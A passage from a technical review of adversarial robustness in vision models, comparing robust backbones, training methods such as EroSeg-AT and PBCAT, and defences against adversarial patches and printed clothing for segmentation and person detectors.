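The learning rate could also have reduced the benefit of starting from a robust backbone. Croce and colleagues trained the whole UPerNet, including the backbone, with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001. When Li and colleagues trained a detector with AdamW without lowering the learning rate for the backbone, the robust backbone lost nearly all of its advantage. The ConvNeXt-T may have lost some of its robustness in the same way, which would make it easier for a network initialized from a clean backbone to catch up. Repeating the 50-epoch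 run with a tenth of the learning rate for the backbone would be an easy way to test this.

Nobody has made the equivalent long run on ADE20K, which would take 768 epochs. The existing results suggest that catching up would be harder there. Training for 128 epochs on ADE20K uses about 2.6 million images, counting repeats, almost exactly as many as 300 epochs on PASCAL VOC. Yet the clean-start UPerNet is still 4.4 points behind at 4/255. It may need longer training because ADE20K has more classes, or it may level off below the robust start, as the detectors did.

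### Panoptic segmentation

Panoptic segmentation combines the two tasks. The network has to give every pixel a class and also separate individual objects, such as two people standing side by side. The usual score is panoptic quality (PQ), which matches predicted segments to true ones when their IoU exceeds 0.5. For each class,

$$\text{PQ} = \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} \text{IoU}}{TP}}_{\text{SQ}} \times \underbrace{\frac{TP}{TP + \tfrac12 FP + \tfrac12 FN}}_{\text{RQ}},$$

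where $TP$ is the number of matches and $FP$ and $FN$ are the unmatched predicted and true segments. Segmentation quality (SQ) measures how well the matched segments fit, and recognition quality (RQ) measures how many segments the network finds without inventing others.

Li and colleagues applied their detection recipe to PanopticFPN, a panoptic network with a feature pyramid, using a robust ResNet-50 and COCO images. The resulting network kept a PQ of 20.6 under their classification attack at 4/255. An earlier benchmark by Daza, Pont-Tuset and Arbeláez reported 15.9 for an adversarially trained PanopticFPN under a weaker attack. The older attack reduces the PQ of an ordinary PanopticFPN to 12.3, while the newer one reduces it to 1.5, so the true improvement is probably larger than 4.7 points.

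Nearly all the improvement is in RQ, which rises from 20.0 to 26.1, while SQ rises only from 72.0 to 72.6. The network finds more segments but doesn't outline them much better. This fits the detection results, where attacks mainly caused missed objects and false detections in the background.

The test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the backbone. Li and colleagues compared their network with a published score, not with a network trained the same way from a clean backbone, and the two projects may differ in many other settings. They also couldn't run their own attack on the older network, because its code and weights aren't public. Their attack takes 20 steps, which has often been too few for semantic segmentation, so 20.6 may also be too high.

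### EroSeg-AT and other new training attacks

More recent work has mostly returned to designing better training perturbations. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce an attack, EroSeg, and a training method that uses it, EroSeg-AT. The attack starts with the pixels whose predictions are easiest to flip and then spreads outward. They argue that a segmentation network uses neighbouring pixels to correct errors, so flipping the easiest pixels first removes some of the support for the harder ones.

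At step $t$, the attack includes a pixel only if the network still classifies it correctly and with a confidence below the threshold

$$\tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}, \qquad \tau_0 = 0.8,\ \beta = 0.8.$$

The threshold is 0.91 after one step, 0.96 after two and 0.98 after three, so the attack soon includes all but the most confidently classified pixels. Foreground pixels also get a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3.

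Song and colleagues trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3, another convolutional segmentation network, with several attacks. These included RP-PGD, a 2025 method that concentrates on object regions and boundaries. The table gives mIoU on PASCAL VOC after training with seven attack steps. The tests used 10 and 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Network | Training attack | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
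| DeepLabv3 | PGD | 65.8 | 38.0 | 25.1 |
| | RP-PGD | 69.3 | 39.1 | 26.0 |
| | EroSeg | 71.5 | 39.9 | 26.6 |
| PSPNet | PGD | 56.2 | 28.4 | 18.0 |
| | RP-PGD | 62.3 | 30.5 | 20.1 |
| | EroSeg | 63.3 | 32.7 | 21.9 |

EroSeg-AT scores best in every column, but after 20 steps it leads plain PGD training by only 1.5 points on DeepLabv3 and 3.9 on PSPNet. Its lead on clean images is larger, at 5.7 and 7.0 points.

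These robustness scores are probably much too high. Song and colleagues didn't use SEA, and they don't report how the trained networks perform against EroSeg itself, which they present as stronger than PGD. Both EroSeg-trained networks lose a third of their mIoU when the attack goes from 10 to 20 steps. DDC-AT lost the same share over the same range, and stronger attacks then reduced its mIoU to zero. The training objective also sums losses on clean and perturbed images, much like the half-clean batches that left other networks with no robustness.

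Song and colleagues don't say whether their ResNet-50 backbones were clean or robust. The earlier methods they build on used clean backbones, so theirs were probably clean too.

A builder could combine the two approaches, since EroSeg changes the training perturbations and PIR-AT changes the starting weights, but the gains may not be additive. In detection, the choice of training perturbations made little difference to Faster R-CNN with either kind of backbone, and Croce and colleagues saw no benefit from training with their stronger losses. To test this, someone could train two UPerNets from the same robust ConvNeXt-T on perturbed images only, one with PGD and one with EroSeg, and evaluate both with SEA.

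## Choosing the backbone and dividing computation with the head

A checkpoint's robustness on ImageNet is a good guide to choosing a robust backbone for adversarial fine-tuning. Li and colleagues tested three robust backbones in three detectors, and in every detector, backbones that were more robust on ImageNet performed better under all three attacks. The choice of backbone can also matter more than the details of training. On COCO, AP50 under the classification attack differed by 4 to 7 points between the least and most robust backbones, whereas changing the training perturbations made a difference of at most 1.4 points for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC.

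### How ImageNet robustness carries over to detection

The ImageNet figures in the table are accuracies under AutoAttack, which counts an image as correct only if the classifier withstands three gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack. The ResNet-50 comes from Salman's group. The other two backbones are ConvNeXt-T, which has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but larger convolution kernels and fewer activation functions. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal trained one of them, and Liu, Dong and colleagues trained the other with a different adversarial training method. All the detectors then followed the same training recipe on COCO at 4/255. Each cell gives AP50 on clean images, followed by AP50 under the classification attack.

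| Detector | ResNet-50 (36.4% on ImageNet) | ConvNeXt-T, Debenedetti (44.4%) | ConvNeXt-T, Liu (48.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 49.3 → 25.5 | 52.9 → 29.8 | 55.4 → 32.4 |
| FCOS | 46.6 → 25.2 | 51.4 → 29.5 | 53.8 → 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 49.1 → 27.7 | 51.6 → 28.9 | 52.0 → 32.0 |

The two ConvNeXt-T columns differ only in their starting weights, so comparing them shows the effect of pretraining quality. Starting from weights with 4.4 points more robust accuracy on ImageNet adds 2.2 to 3.1 points of AP50 under attack. Replacing the ResNet-50 with Liu's ConvNeXt-T adds 4.3 to 6.9 points, but this changes both the architecture and the pretraining method, so we can't attribute the whole gain to ConvNeXt.

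For Faster R-CNN and FCOS, each extra point on ImageNet corresponds to 0.5 to 0.6 points of AP50 under attack, both between the ResNet-50 and Debenedetti's ConvNeXt-T and between the two ConvNeXt-Ts. DN-DETR gains only 0.15 AP50 per ImageNet point from the change of architecture, but 0.7 from better pretraining. It also gains the least of the three detectors from ConvNeXt on clean images, so the architecture may suit it less. Half a point of AP50 per ImageNet point is a reasonable first guess for a new checkpoint, but this estimate is based on three backbones and apparently one training run for each detector.

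A little under half of the 6.9-point gain under attack comes from higher clean accuracy. Faster R-CNN keeps 52% of its clean AP50 under attack with the ResNet-50 and 58% with Liu's ConvNeXt-T. If it kept only 52% with the ConvNeXt-T, its higher clean score would still bring it to 28.7 under attack.

Small objects remain a problem. Liu's ConvNeXt-T raises their COCO AP under the classification attack by about a third, but only to between 7.1 and 8.6. A better backbone probably won't solve this for applications that depend on detecting distant pedestrians.

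### Comparisons between segmentation networks

The link is harder to test in segmentation because Croce and colleagues paired each kind of backbone with a different decoder. On PASCAL VOC, their PSPNet with a robust ResNet-50 keeps 47.7 mIoU at 4/255, while their UPerNet with a robust ConvNeXt-T keeps 64.9. The ConvNeXt-T is 14.5 points more robust on ImageNet, which fits the link, but the two networks also used different optimizers and learning rates. Testing a UPerNet with a robust ResNet-50 would show how much of the 17-point gap is due to the backbone.

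On ADE20K, the model whose backbone is more robust on ImageNet does better at 4/255 but worse at 8/255. The ConvNeXt-T in UPerNet has 49.5% accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 44.4% for the robust ViT-S in Segmenter. After fine-tuning with the same number of epochs and attack steps, UPerNet has an mIoU of 17.2 at 4/255, against 14.9 for Segmenter. At 8/255, Segmenter has an mIoU of 5.3 and labels 33.3% of pixels correctly, while UPerNet has 4.9 and 26.4%.

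The decoders differ here too, so they, rather than the backbones, may explain the reversal. Even so, a ranking at one budget may not hold at another, and most public ImageNet figures are for 4/255. Anyone who expects stronger attacks should fine-tune two candidates and compare them at the larger budget.

### Larger backbones

ConvNeXt-S has the same design as ConvNeXt-T but more blocks and roughly twice as many parameters. Using it instead of ConvNeXt-T in UPerNet with PIR-AT improves robustness only slightly. On PASCAL VOC, mIoU rises from 64.9 to 66.0 at 4/255 and from 34.6 to 36.4 at 8/255, but pixel accuracy at 8/255 falls from 71.7% to 71.0%. On ADE20K, mIoU rises by 0.7 points at 4/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

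Halmosi and colleagues tested the same two sizes with four SEA losses. The scores differed by at most 3.5 points, and the smaller network sometimes scored higher.

These comparisons probably understate the value of size, because the ConvNeXt-S had only 50 epochs of adversarial pretraining and the ConvNeXt-T had 300. Even so, the ConvNeXt-S was 2.9 points more robust on ImageNet, so a gain of one or two points in segmentation is roughly what we would expect from the detection results. Nobody has published a comparison with equal pretraining.

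A small backbone with robust pretraining is a better choice than a larger one with clean pretraining. With the same fine-tuning on PASCAL VOC, UPerNet scores 64.9 at 4/255 with a robust ConvNeXt-T and 61.6 with the larger, clean ConvNeXt-S.

### Moving computation from the head to the backbone

Li and colleagues concluded that the backbone matters more than the head for robustness, so they enlarged the backbone in their three ConvNeXt-T detectors, increasing its third stage from nine blocks to twelve. This raised the backbone's size from 27.6 to 31.2 million parameters and its computation from 91.0 to 105.4 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image.

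They then made the heads cheaper. In Faster R-CNN and FCOS, they cut the number of channels from 256 to 192. In DN-DETR, they cut the transformer encoder from six layers to three. A convolution's weights and computation grow with the product of its input and output channels, so reducing both to three quarters leaves

$$\left(\frac{192}{256}\right)^2 \approx 0.56$$

of the original computation.

The table shows each detector before and after the redesign. "Head" here means everything outside the backbone, including any feature pyramid. Speed is in frames per second on an NVIDIA 3090.

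| Detector | Head parameters (millions) | Head GFLOPs | Total GFLOPs | Speed | Clean AP50 | AP50, classification attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 17.7 → 7.3 | 118.1 → 64.3 | 209.1 → 169.7 | 25.4 → 25.6 | 55.4 → 56.5 | 32.4 → 33.3 |
| FCOS | 8.2 → 4.8 | 119.0 → 68.0 | 210.0 → 173.4 | 24.5 → 25.3 | 53.8 → 55.0 | 31.7 → 33.3 |
| DN-DETR | 20.2 → 16.0 | 12.4 → 8.8 | 103.4 → 114.2 | 20.0 → 20.1 | 52.0 → 53.0 | 32.0 → 32.8 |

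All three detectors improve by 0.8 to 1.6 points under the classification attack and run at least as fast as before. AP50 also rises under the other two attacks. Any one of these gains could be noise, but it is encouraging that three separately trained detectors all improved.

The experiment deepened the backbone and thinned the head at the same time, so it doesn't show that a thinner head makes a detector more robust. The deeper backbone may account for the whole gain, or it may have produced a larger gain that the thinner head partly offset. Two more runs per detector would separate these effects: one with the deeper backbone and the original head, and one with the original backbone and the thinner head.

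It is also unclear whether the redesign improves robustness specifically. Clean AP50 rises by 1.0 to 1.2 points, about as much as AP50 under attack, and Faster R-CNN under attack keeps almost the same share of its clean score as it did before the redesign. Giving the backbone more of the computation might help an ordinary detector just as much.

DN-DETR's head already used little computation, so the deeper backbone raises the total by 10% rather than really reallocating computation from the head, but the measured speed stays the same.

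The Faster R-CNN figures are also inconsistent. Reducing every layer from 256 to 192 channels would leave at least 56% of the head's 17.7 million parameters, or about 10 million, but Li and colleagues list 7.3 million. Some other part of the head must also have shrunk, so anyone reproducing the design should check the actual configuration.

A detector can lose 20 to 60% of its head parameters without a net loss of accuracy or robustness if the backbone gets slightly deeper. But a deeper backbone needs its own adversarial pretraining. Li and colleagues repeated Liu's ImageNet training for the twelve-block version, and anyone who changes the depth again would have to do the same.

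### Available checkpoints and the cost of making one

RobustBench has many adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, but they don't cover every architecture, and some need small changes before they fit into a detector. For example, the ConvNeXt checkpoints that Croce and colleagues used replace the usual first layer, which cuts the image into patches, with a stack of convolutions. The backbone code has to match this, or the first layer's weights won't load. Croce and colleagues also had to initialize Segmenter with a ViT-S trained at 224 × 224 pixels, because they found no robust version at the 384 × 384 resolution that Segmenter normally uses.

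The main gap is YOLO, a widely used family of fast one-stage detectors. *PBCAT* left out YOLO models because their backbones are custom designs, and no robust checkpoints for them were available in 2025. Li and colleagues expected the method to work on YOLO if someone trained such a backbone. *AdROD* (2026), a newer defence for driving, starts its YOLO detector from ordinary COCO weights, so it can't show what a robust starting backbone would add.

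Adversarial pretraining usually takes three or four times as much computation as ordinary pretraining. Croce and colleagues point out that some robust ImageNet models use only one attack step, which would reduce this to about twice as much.

Training a larger network for fewer epochs may be a better use of the same computation. ConvNeXt-S needs roughly twice as much computation per image as ConvNeXt-T, so training it for 50 epochs took about a third as much computation as training ConvNeXt-T for 300. ConvNeXt-S was still more robust on ImageNet. However, it is slower to run, which may matter more in a deployed detector than a one-time saving in training computation.

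*PBCAT* reports that ordinary adversarial fine-tuning of Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR on COCO takes 26 to 34 hours on eight NVIDIA 3090 GPUs. It is therefore practical to try two or three downloaded backbones before choosing one.

### General-purpose encoders

Many builders now start from a general-purpose encoder instead of an ImageNet classifier. One such encoder is DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels on a large curated image collection. Users usually freeze the encoder and train a small head for each task. This works very well on clean images. With a trained decoder, a frozen DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, reaches 63.0 mIoU on ADE20K, about twice the clean score of the robust UPerNet. However, DINOv3 is a far larger network and was trained on more data.

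Without adversarial training, these encoders aren't robust. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the smallest DINOv2 with a segmentation head on PASCAL VOC. Fifty steps of PGD at only 3/255 lowered mIoU from 79.3 to 10.5. In depth estimation, where the network predicts a distance for every pixel, the error rose from 0.55 to 6.41. The PIR-AT UPerNet keeps 64.9 mIoU on the same dataset under SEA, a stronger attack, with a larger budget. The two studies used different heads and test settings, but that can't explain a gap of more than 50 points. *Beyond Classification* (2025) also reports that plain PGD severely degrades the smallest DINOv2, although blur and JPEG compression have little effect on it.

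A larger encoder may not improve robustness. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compared three sizes of DINOv2 for detecting defects in photographs of manufactured objects. Under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and with a defence in place, the two larger encoders scored 13 to 18 points below the smallest on a pixel-level measure. This may be because deeper networks amplify perturbations more. But the smallest encoder also performs best with this method on clean images, so robustness may not explain the whole gap.

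Sharing one frozen encoder between tasks creates a further risk. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that pushes the encoder's features away from their clean values without using any task head. One perturbed image can then disrupt both segmentation and classification. An attacker who knows which public encoder a system uses can download it and prepare the attack without seeing the system's head. Attacks designed for a specific head do more damage to that head's task but transfer less well to others.

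Belousov and colleagues propose a defence that leaves the encoder unchanged. It rounds each colour value to one of a few levels, spreads the rounding error over neighbouring pixels, and then blurs the image. With three levels, the DINOv2 network scores 72.1 mIoU on clean images and 71.4 under PGD. However, the PGD attack was computed without accounting for the defence. Blurring alone scores 69.4 in the same test, even though an attacker can easily compute gradients through a blur.

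They also tested an attacker who approximates the gradient of the rounding step, and report that the defence still worked. That is a better test, but stronger attacks have broken similar input transformations for classifiers, so I wouldn't use this defence as a substitute for a robust backbone.

Adversarially trained versions of these encoders exist. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP, DINO and DINOv2 encoders on ImageNet at 4/255 to judge how similar two images look. They are natural candidates for segmentation, but a frozen one needs careful testing because the frozen robust DINO that Kowalczuk's group tested failed under attacks through the segmentation output. Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network might work better.

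### A short decision guide

- For a new detector, start with a robust ConvNeXt-T if the code supports it, and otherwise a robust ResNet-50. Check that its adversarial training used the ℓ∞ norm and a budget close to the one you care about.
- Between checkpoints of the same architecture, take the one with the higher AutoAttack accuracy. Ignore differences of a point or two, which probably matter less than how easily the checkpoint fits your code.
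- Choose a larger backbone only if you can afford the slower inference. In segmentation, expect a gain of about one or two points.
- If speed is fixed, try a thinner head before a smaller backbone, and measure clean accuracy on small objects as well as the overall score.
- If your architecture has no robust checkpoint, consider a detector that accepts a ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt-T before paying for new pretraining. If you do have to pretrain, try a short run with one or two attack steps first.
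- Treat a frozen general-purpose encoder as vulnerable until it has withstood an attack through your own head.

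## Whether the robustness holds against patches and printed textures

A detector that resists faint changes to every pixel may still miss a person who holds a board or wears a shirt printed with an adversarial pattern. An attacker has to alter the image file or hack the camera to add a faint perturbation, but can use a printed pattern without doing either, which makes it the more realistic threat outdoors. The pattern changes only the pixels that show it, but it can change them by as much as a printer and a camera can reproduce.

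Adversarial training that changes each pixel value by at most 4/255 never exposes the network to anything like a patch. AdvPatch, a standard attack on person detectors, puts a square patch on each person, with an edge one fifth of the diagonal of the person's box. For a box 100 pixels wide and 300 high in a 416 × 416 image, the edge is about 63 pixels and the patch covers 2.3% of the image. If the patch changes every value it covers by half the brightness range, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 55, while a change of 4/255 to every value in the image has a norm of only 11. By contrast, training on patches alone leaves the rest of the image unperturbed.

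The printed pattern is also at a disadvantage because one design has to work across many scenes, angles and lighting conditions, whereas PGD computes a new perturbation for each image. In classification, *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) found that adversarial training with PGD had limited effect against three well-known physical attacks, and that training on adversarial rectangles worked much better. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) demonstrates that patches can mislead segmentation networks too, even on pixels they don't cover. However, the evidence on robust backbones comes from detectors, mostly person detectors.

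### How PBCAT makes its training images

PBCAT, which Li and colleagues published in 2025, extends the ℓ∞ recipe for robust backbones to patches. It starts from the same robust ResNet-50 and trains on COCO with FreeAT, using eight replays per batch. It perturbs each image as follows:

1. Give each labelled object a 50% chance of a square patch, placed at random near the centre of its box. A patch in a fixed position would give away where the box is. The patch's edge is √2/5 of the box's diagonal, so on a square box it covers 16% of the area.
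2. Divide the patch into 8 × 8 sub-patches and compute the average size of the loss gradient in each.
3. Keep the half with the largest gradients, where changes should do the most damage.
4. Perturb those sub-patches strongly and the whole image faintly.

If the mask $M$ is 1 in the kept sub-patches and 0 elsewhere, the total perturbation is

$$\delta = \delta_p \odot M + \delta_g, \qquad \|\delta_p\|_\infty \le \tfrac{64}{255}, \qquad \|\delta_g\|_\infty \le \tfrac{4}{255}.$$

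Earlier patch-training methods for classifiers ran the network several times to find a good patch location, and a detector would need to repeat that search for every object. PBCAT computes the gradients for the patches, the faint perturbation and the weight update in one backward pass. Training took 38 to 48 hours on eight GPUs, 10 to 16 hours more than the ℓ∞ recipe. Most of the extra time went to choosing sub-patches on the CPU.

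### Results on three detectors

AdvTexture covers clothes with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes the pattern look like camouflage. Their tests put a rendered person into background photographs, while the AdvPatch test uses real photographs from the Inria Person dataset. PGDPatch, a purely digital attack, puts a separate patch on every object in COCO images. All four attacks had full access to the detector. The scores are AP50.

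| Detector | Training | PGDPatch | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 18.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | ℓ∞ (MTD), clean backbone | – | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| | ℓ∞ recipe, robust backbone | 30.7 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | PBCAT | 37.8 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 17.6 | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | ℓ∞ recipe, robust backbone | 26.7 | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
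| | PBCAT | 27.8 | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 7.3 | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | ℓ∞ recipe, robust backbone | 32.0 | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 32.7 | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

On Faster R-CNN, ℓ∞ training protects substantially against patterns that were not used in training. Li and colleagues also tested ten defences built for patches, such as masking suspicious regions, and none kept more than 6.0 AP50 against either texture. They write that ℓ∞ training outperformed all ten, but Jedi (64.4) and SAC (57.1) did better against AdvPatch.

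The other detectors benefit much less reliably. The ℓ∞ recipe lowers FCOS's score under AdvPatch by 24 points and leaves DN-DETR with a score of 0.0 against textures. The worst scores of the three recipe-trained detectors differ by only 3.4 points under faint ℓ∞ perturbations, but they are 30.5, 17.7 and 0.0 under these three person attacks. A good ℓ∞ result therefore doesn't predict how well a detector will withstand adversarial clothing.

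PBCAT beats the ℓ∞ recipe in every column, but DN-DETR still scores only 16.8 against AdvTexture, and FCOS only 26.0 against AdvCaT. On general COCO objects, PBCAT's gain over the recipe is 7.1 points for Faster R-CNN and about one point for the others. The smaller gains may be partly due to weaker training patches, since FCOS and DN-DETR were trained with smaller patches and a perturbation limit of 32/255.

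On clean Inria photographs, PBCAT's Faster R-CNN scores 95.4, compared with 96.2 after ordinary training. Inria is a lenient test of clean accuracy, since the ℓ∞ recipe also loses almost nothing on it but loses 13 points on COCO.

### Ablations and the missing backbone test

The next table shows how changes to PBCAT's training affect Faster R-CNN.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
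| Full PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint global perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Random half of the sub-patches | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Top 30% of sub-patches | 51.3 | 43.7 | 52.6 |
| Top 70% of sub-patches | 63.0 | 19.0 | 43.7 |
| 16 sub-patches instead of 64 | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 16 sub-patches, patch edge doubled | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

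Training on patches alone fails against textures and, surprisingly, against patches, where it scores slightly below ordinary training. Adding the faint global perturbation doubles the AdvPatch score. This may be because the backbone otherwise loses its robustness to faint changes, much as it does in clean fine-tuning.

Training with larger patches doesn't solve the problem of larger patterns. Doubling the patch's edge length quadruples its area, so it covers 64% of a square box before the selection step. Li and colleagues guess that this destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Even a 50% longer edge lowers the AdvCaT score from 46.2 to 38.5, though it raises the AdvPatch score by two points.

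The AdvTexture score is very sensitive to the settings, dropping from 60.2 to 19.0 when training keeps 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50%. Two of the ablation tables list the full method at 63.3 instead of 60.2, with no explanation. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same attacks they used for the main results, so scores on a new attack are likely to be somewhat lower.

No ablation isolates the effect of the robust backbone. Li and colleagues state that successful adversarial training of a detector requires one, but they don't report PBCAT from a clean backbone. The nearest comparison is between the MTD detector, which starts from a clean backbone, and the ℓ∞ recipe, which scores 1.5 points higher against AdvPatch, 5.1 against AdvCaT and 29.1 against AdvTexture. The training losses also differ, but the choice of loss made little difference in Li and colleagues' ℓ∞ experiments,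 so the robust backbone and its accompanying settings probably explain most of the AdvTexture gap. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one attack on one detector. The run with patches alone presumably also started from the robust backbone. If so, a robust start is clearly not sufficient.

### Clothes made for the detector

The PBCAT test with real clothes used four videos, and the detector found the person in most frames. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for nine defences. These include a Faster R-CNN trained from a robust backbone with the ℓ∞ recipe, but not PBCAT.

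Their attack optimizes the texture without the tiling and camouflage constraints. In rendered images, the recipe's detector kept 62.7 AP50 against a texture made for an undefended Faster R-CNN, while the next-best defence kept 7.6. A texture made for the recipe's detector lowered its AP50 to 6.0, far below its scores against AdvTexture and AdvCaT. PBCAT's scores of 60.2 and 56.4 were measured against those same constrained textures, and might also fall against a freely optimized texture made for its detector.

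Zhang and colleagues then printed the textures on shirts and trousers and filmed two actors turning in a circle. The table shows the percentage of frames in which the detector did not detect the person with confidence above 0.5.

| Clothes made for | Undefended detector | ℓ∞ recipe, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Recipe's detector | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| Three detectors jointly | 96.1 | 64.8 |

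The "single set" in the title is the jointly optimized clothes, which beat all nine defences. The detector with the robust backbone did best, but it still missed the person in 64.8% of the frames. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames.

The same group later confirmed the contrast in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). The recipe's detector scored 99.0 and 100 AP50 on videos of AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes made for an undefended detector. But its AP50 fell to 9.6 in a digital test when AdvTshirt, an attack designed for printing on T-shirts that covers a larger area than AdvPatch, was aimed directly at it. Much of the protection depends on the attacker not having the weights. The recipe's trained detectors are public, so anyone who deploys one should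 assume that an attacker can download it.

The proposed remedy leaves the detector unchanged. It splits the image into details at several scales and blurs regions where they are unusually strong. An attacker can avoid the blurring with a low-contrast pattern, but the adversarially trained detector handles such patterns fairly well. Together, the blurring and this detector keep an AP50 of 88.0 against AdvPatch, 62.0 against AdvTshirt, 70.1 against AdvTexture and 54.6 against AdvCaT, even when the attacker knows about the blurring. With an ordinary detector, the same blurring keeps only 4.7 against AdvCaT, so the adversarially trained detector is essential. The full method raises processing time from 22.5 to 56.8 milliseconds per image. Nobody has published a test of the blurring with PBCAT, though the combination is an obvious one.

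### Training with a few hundred images

All these detectors trained on COCO, but a builder may have only a few hundred images from the site where the camera will run. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau et al., 2026) trained a car detector on 780 images from a fixed street camera. It started from an ordinary YOLOv3 that had further training on aerial photographs of cars, rather than from a robust backbone.

ARMOR blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes and puts patches of random noise on the cars. It then mixes the original images back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out images reports many false cars in ordinary scenes. ARMOR doesn't use adversarial training. Wang and colleagues also tried adversarial fine-tuning, but found it highly unstable and left out the results. The instability fits the argument that adversarial training from a clean start needs a lot of data, though it doesn't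 show whether a robust backbone would have helped.

Against a car-roof patch made to attack the defended detector, mean confidence on true cars was 0.62 with ARMOR and 0.14 with ordinary fine-tuning. Changing the attack lowered ARMOR's mean confidence to 0.48, just under the usual detection threshold of 0.5. Against printed patches made to attack the starting model, mean confidence was 0.75 with ARMOR and 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning. On clean toy cars with motion blur, ARMOR's confidence was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning.

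Under the defence-aware patch, however, ordinary fine-tuning had almost the same AP as ARMOR (0.95 against 0.97). The fine-tuned detector still scored the attacked cars above nearly everything else in the scene, so a lower confidence threshold might have recovered many of them. That may work only for a fixed camera with a simple background. A useful next experiment would apply ARMOR's changes to a detector with a robust backbone, using the same 780 images.

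### What to test before outdoor use

An assessor should start with patterns made for the exact weights and any preprocessing that will run on the camera. The recipe's detector had a failure rate of 5.5% against clothes made for an ordinary detector, but 76.6% against clothes made for the recipe's detector itself. The tests should also include several patch sizes and whole garments without camouflage or tiling constraints. Making the patch's edge 50% longer removed the whole benefit of FNC, a defence that limits unusually large features.

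At least some of the patterns should be printed, because the ranking of defences can change in physical tests. Li and colleagues argue that digital tests are sufficient because attacks usually weaken in print. But Jedi, which had the best score of the nine defences against the jointly optimized texture in rendered images, failed in 87.5% of frames when the texture was printed on clothes, and four other defences did better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar reversal for PAD, which did well digitally but often mistook people for patches in real photographs. That benchmark has no adversarially trained detectors and leaves clothing to future work.

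The filming should cover the angles, distances and light levels of the actual site, and should include the same person in ordinary clothes as a control. In the clothing tests of Zhang and colleagues, most defences worked better at greater distances but the recipe's detector didn't, probably because it is poor at detecting small objects. Without the control, an assessor can't tell whether the detector missed the person because of the adversarial clothes or would have missed them anyway.

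Averages over all angles can also hide weak spots. From the front, the clothes succeeded in more than 80% of frames whatever the defence, and the camera sees only that view of someone walking toward it. *AdvScene* (2026) could help map such weak spots, as it tests one fixed patch across controlled changes of view in a reconstructed real scene. The pass mark should use the confidence threshold and number of frames that trigger the real alarm, since AP depends on neither.

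The attacks used for testing need regular updating. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports clothes that fool detectors more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while AdvCaT's success varies widely with angle. Adding a thermal camera may not help much. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports success rates of at least 70% against each of eight defences, including adversarial training. A detector trained on patches also needs retesting against ordinary ℓ∞ attacks, because the PBCAT results don't cover them.
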